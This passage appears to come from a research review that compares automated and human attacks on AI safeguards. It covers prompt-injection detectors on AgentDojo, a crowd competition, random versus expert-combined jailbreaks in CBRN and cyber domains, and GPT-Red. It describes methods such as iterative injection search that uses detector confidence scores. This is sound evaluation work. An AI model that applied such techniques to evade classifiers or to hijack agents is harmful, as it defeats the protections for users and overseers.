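The 96% is weak evidence about gradient-based attacks in general, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence, and chose GCG only for RPO. It also doesn't help show whether gradient-based attacks predict how well a defence resists people. The people in the study attacked other defences, so none of the 12 has both a gradient-based score and a human result.

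### Four detectors of prompt injection

Four of the 12 defences are separate detectors, which makes them the closest in design to safety classifiers. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small fine-tuned language models, and Model Armor is a Google product whose workings are private. Each reads material that an AI agent is about to process and flags hidden instructions. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for office and travel tasks.

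Nasr and colleagues had a language model write an injection, test it and revise it, up to 800 times per case. At each attempt, the search had access to the detector's confidence score and whether the detector had raised an alarm. The table gives the search's success rate with two models running the agent. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed when nobody attacked it.

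| Detector | Search success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search success, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one. Protect AI's detector disrupted ordinary tasks just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. The 81% attack success rate for Protect AI with GPT-5 Mini is higher than the rate without any detector. This may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded tasks that the detector made impossible for the attacker by blacking out the secret the attacker wanted.

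The benchmark also includes a fixed attack template, which never succeeded against the GPT-5 Mini agent, with or without a detector. Testing with the template alone would therefore have given no basis for choosing among the detectors, although the search succeeded against them at rates from 49% to 81%.

These rates probably overstate how often ordinary users would get past a safety classifier, partly because few attackers see a confidence score. Injection detectors also have a harder task. A planted instruction may be an innocent request, such as to send an email, that is harmful only because an outsider wrote it, whereas a safety classifier usually has some harmful content to recognise. Even without confidence scores, though, people who could see only the agent's reasoning and actions produced hundreds of successful injections against the detectors.

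### One algorithm against a crowd

The human attackers were among more than 500 participants in a public competition with $20,000 in prizes. The search succeeded on 69% of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both it and the participants attempted. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, so Nasr and colleagues give the human success rate as 100%.

The two numbers measure different things. Suppose 300 people try each of the 29 scenarios, and each person has an independent 2% chance of success on each one. The chance that at least one person succeeds on a given scenario is 99.8%, and the chance that the group succeeds on all 29 is about 93%. The group would then usually score 100% even though about 98% of individual efforts had failed.

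The search ran only once per scenario. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of five runs would succeed 99.7% of the time. Some scenarios are probably harder than others, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and expect repeating the search to help considerably.

Individual people's results were much closer to the search's. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two people. This comparison is rough as well, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

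The figure a test should predict depends on who will attack. On a public chat service, one person can find a working prompt and share it with thousands of others, so the best result from a crowd matters. An internal tool with 50 users is more likely to face a few people working alone.

Judged by the success rate per submission, a third possible criterion, PromptGuard appears to make agents less safe. With Gemini 2.5 Flash running the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard on the same task. The rate was higher with PromptGuard for five of the six models in that challenge. A detector that only blocks text is unlikely to help an attacker. The organisers didn't tell participants which agents had a defence, so the difference probably comes from who took part in each challenge, how much they had practised and how often they resubmitted a prompt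 that worked.

### An expert and a random generator with the same building blocks

Much of the gap so far between people and algorithms could come from the different inputs they could try. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgement with random choice when both drew on the same material.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. The researchers ran the attacks on flagship models from four companies through the companies' own interfaces, so any safety classifiers the companies apply there were in place. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers called an attack universal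 if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. But the average success rates of the two sets of attacks were closely correlated across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five domains (Spearman correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the red-teamer exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not find new ones.

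This is the best evidence in these studies that a cheap automated test can predict how well a person's attacks will rank. Such a test may still predict their level of success poorly, since the expert's attacks were universal 12 times as often as the random ones on one model and 26 times as often on the other.

The design of the comparison favoured a high correlation. Both sets used the same 67 techniques and divided their attacks about evenly among the same 23 core strategies, so the red-teamer could only choose what to add to each strategy. Unlike the people in the other experiments, the red-teamer did not talk to the models or revise an attack after a refusal. If the ten combinations were independent, the correlation's 95% interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.98, but they come from only two models. The same automated judge scored both sets and missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that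 people recognised, most often in biology. These misses could make a domain look safer than it is in both sets.

Neither set shows which of the two strongest models is more robust, because neither contained a universal attack on them. None of the attacks used gradients. Timm and colleagues left out GCG and every other method that refines an attack against a live target because of the cost, but noted that such methods can be particularly effective where fixed attacks stop making progress.

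The leaderboard and the results on RR and LAT together suggest that the choice of perturbation set matters more than whether a person or a program searches it. Random sampling within the expert's set of techniques found the weak domains. GCG used the models' gradients to guide a much more directed search, but it could only add tokens to an unchanged request, and it did not reveal a 24-point difference between two models.

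### Automated attackers that write like people

Programs that write whole messages have since matched people on at least one test. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections. It was trained against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. The training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

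The researchers tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, which its training had not included. GPT-5.5, an ordinary chat model, roughly matched the human red-teamers when told to write a single attack. It did better when it could test its drafts on the target. GPT-Red did best, succeeding in far more scenarios than the human red-teamers had.

OpenAI built GPT-Red, ran the comparison and uses the results to train its products, so an independent test would be more convincing. In its usual set-up, GPT-Red also has more access than an ordinary outsider, because it can query the target repeatedly and sometimes sees the target's token probabilities. Its attacks are prompt injections, so the result does not show that it would beat people at getting harmful requests past a safety classifier.

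The human success rate in the competition depends on whether one counts attempts or models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, so the success rate across models was 100%.

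GPT-Red does not compute gradients through its target, and Wallace and colleagues regard suffix-optimising algorithms as a separate, complementary approach. GPT-Red's success is therefore a reason to expect more from automated tests that write messages, but it doesn't make a GCG or PGD score a better predictor of resistance to human-written jailbreaks.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported that an automated black-box method had defeated safety classifiers in commercial use that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing. A classifier's record against people can therefore overstate its strength, just as a low GCG score can, and a developer who has only one of the two results can't infer the other from it.
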